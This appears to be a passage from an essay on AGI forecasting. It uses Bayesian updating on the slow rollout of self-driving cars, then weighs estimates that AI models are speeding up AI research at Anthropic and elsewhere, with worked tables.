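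Bayes' rule shows how much evidence should change a probability. Someone who, before hearing about self-driving cars, gave AGI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2033 started with odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if AGI will arrive by 2033 divided by its probability if AGI will not.

The evidence is that cars took 16 years to get from Google's ten routes in 2010 to a taxi service in ten cities. Let w be the probability that driving is a good guide to AGI. If it is a good guide, suppose that progress this slow is only a quarter as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2033. If it is not, slow progress is equally likely either way. The likelihood ratio is then

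w × 0.25 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − 0.75w.

With w at 0.3, the ratio is 0.775. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.33, and the probability falls from 30 to 25 percent.

| Chance that driving is a good guide (w) | Forecast that started at 30 percent | Forecast that started at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 48% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% |

Only someone nearly certain that driving is a good guide should change a forecast drastically. A value of 0.3 seems reasonable, because some intellectual work shares driving's problem of rare failures, but most does not. Driving is also a single case, and people remember it because it was late. According to a reader's comment on Brooks's post, experts in 2014 thought a program that could beat the best Go players was at least ten years away. A program beat one of those players in 2016. That same year, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton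 erred in the other direction by predicting that AI would do radiologists' work within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and demand for them has grown.

Direct evidence about AI should count for more than the cars. Suppose the progress of coding and research agents in 2026 is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2033 as if it will not. The forecast then rises from 25 percent to 40, which more than reverses the effect of the cars. The factor of two is a judgement, but even a factor of 1.5 would raise the forecast to 33 percent, slightly above where it stood before the cars were counted. Christiano had already taken the cars into account in his 30 percent, so anyone who starts from his figure should not lower it for them again.

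### When AI speeds up its own research

An AI model that can program and run experiments can help build the next model, so a company's progress in AI may speed up as its models improve. A better robotaxi brings its maker more fares and more recordings, but people still have to improve the software. Mowshowitz made this objection to Karpathy in 2025. He said AI was already speeding up AI research, so he found it strange to expect the next ten years to bring about as much progress as the last ten.

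Anthropic measures this help on a scale that resembles the SAE levels for cars. At the top level, AI does a task with no human involvement. At the level below, it does most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Claude had reached the second-highest level in about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It had not reached the top level in any of the work Anthropic measured. Claude also did much of the rating, which makes the exact percentage less certain.

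The same arrangement in a car would be only Level 2 on the SAE scale. By that standard, about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research was as automated as a supervised Tesla, and none was as automated as a Waymo. OpenAI was in a similar position in September. More than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities, according to Fortune (2026).

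Even supervised help from AI seems to have sped up AI development. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a set of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimated speedup fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

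A faster pace would make a forecast like Karpathy's much shorter. The table shows how long ten years of remaining work at the old pace would take under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Years needed |
|---|---|
| The old pace continues | 10 |
| All the work goes 1.4 times as fast | 7.1 |
| All the work goes 1.9 times as fast | 5.3 |
| Half goes 1.9 times as fast, and the rest stays at the old pace | 7.6 |
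| All the work goes 1.9 times as fast, and the pace then doubles every two years | 3.0 |

The fourth row may be the most realistic, since METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, and messy work may not speed up as much. The last row requires each better model to speed up research more than the one before. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts this will happen, arguing in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

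In a simple model of such a threshold, one unit of improvement lets AI add g more units, which lead to another g², and so on. If g is below 1, the additions shrink and the total is 1/(1 − g). If Naam's threshold corresponds to g = 1, then g is 0.1 to 0.2 today, and one unit of human progress becomes only 1.11 to 1.25 units. Naam wrote in September 2026 that he saw no signs of acceleration, and METR's November estimate counts against that. But a one-time doubling in research speed doesn't mean that research will keep speeding itself up indefinitely.

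Self-improvement therefore weakens the comparison with cars most for work done on a computer, where an agent can write a program, test it and try again within minutes. It helps less where people have to wait for failures to show up in the real world. Capable coding agents were widely available throughout 2026, yet at the end of November Waymo still had no permanent fix for its freeway failures.
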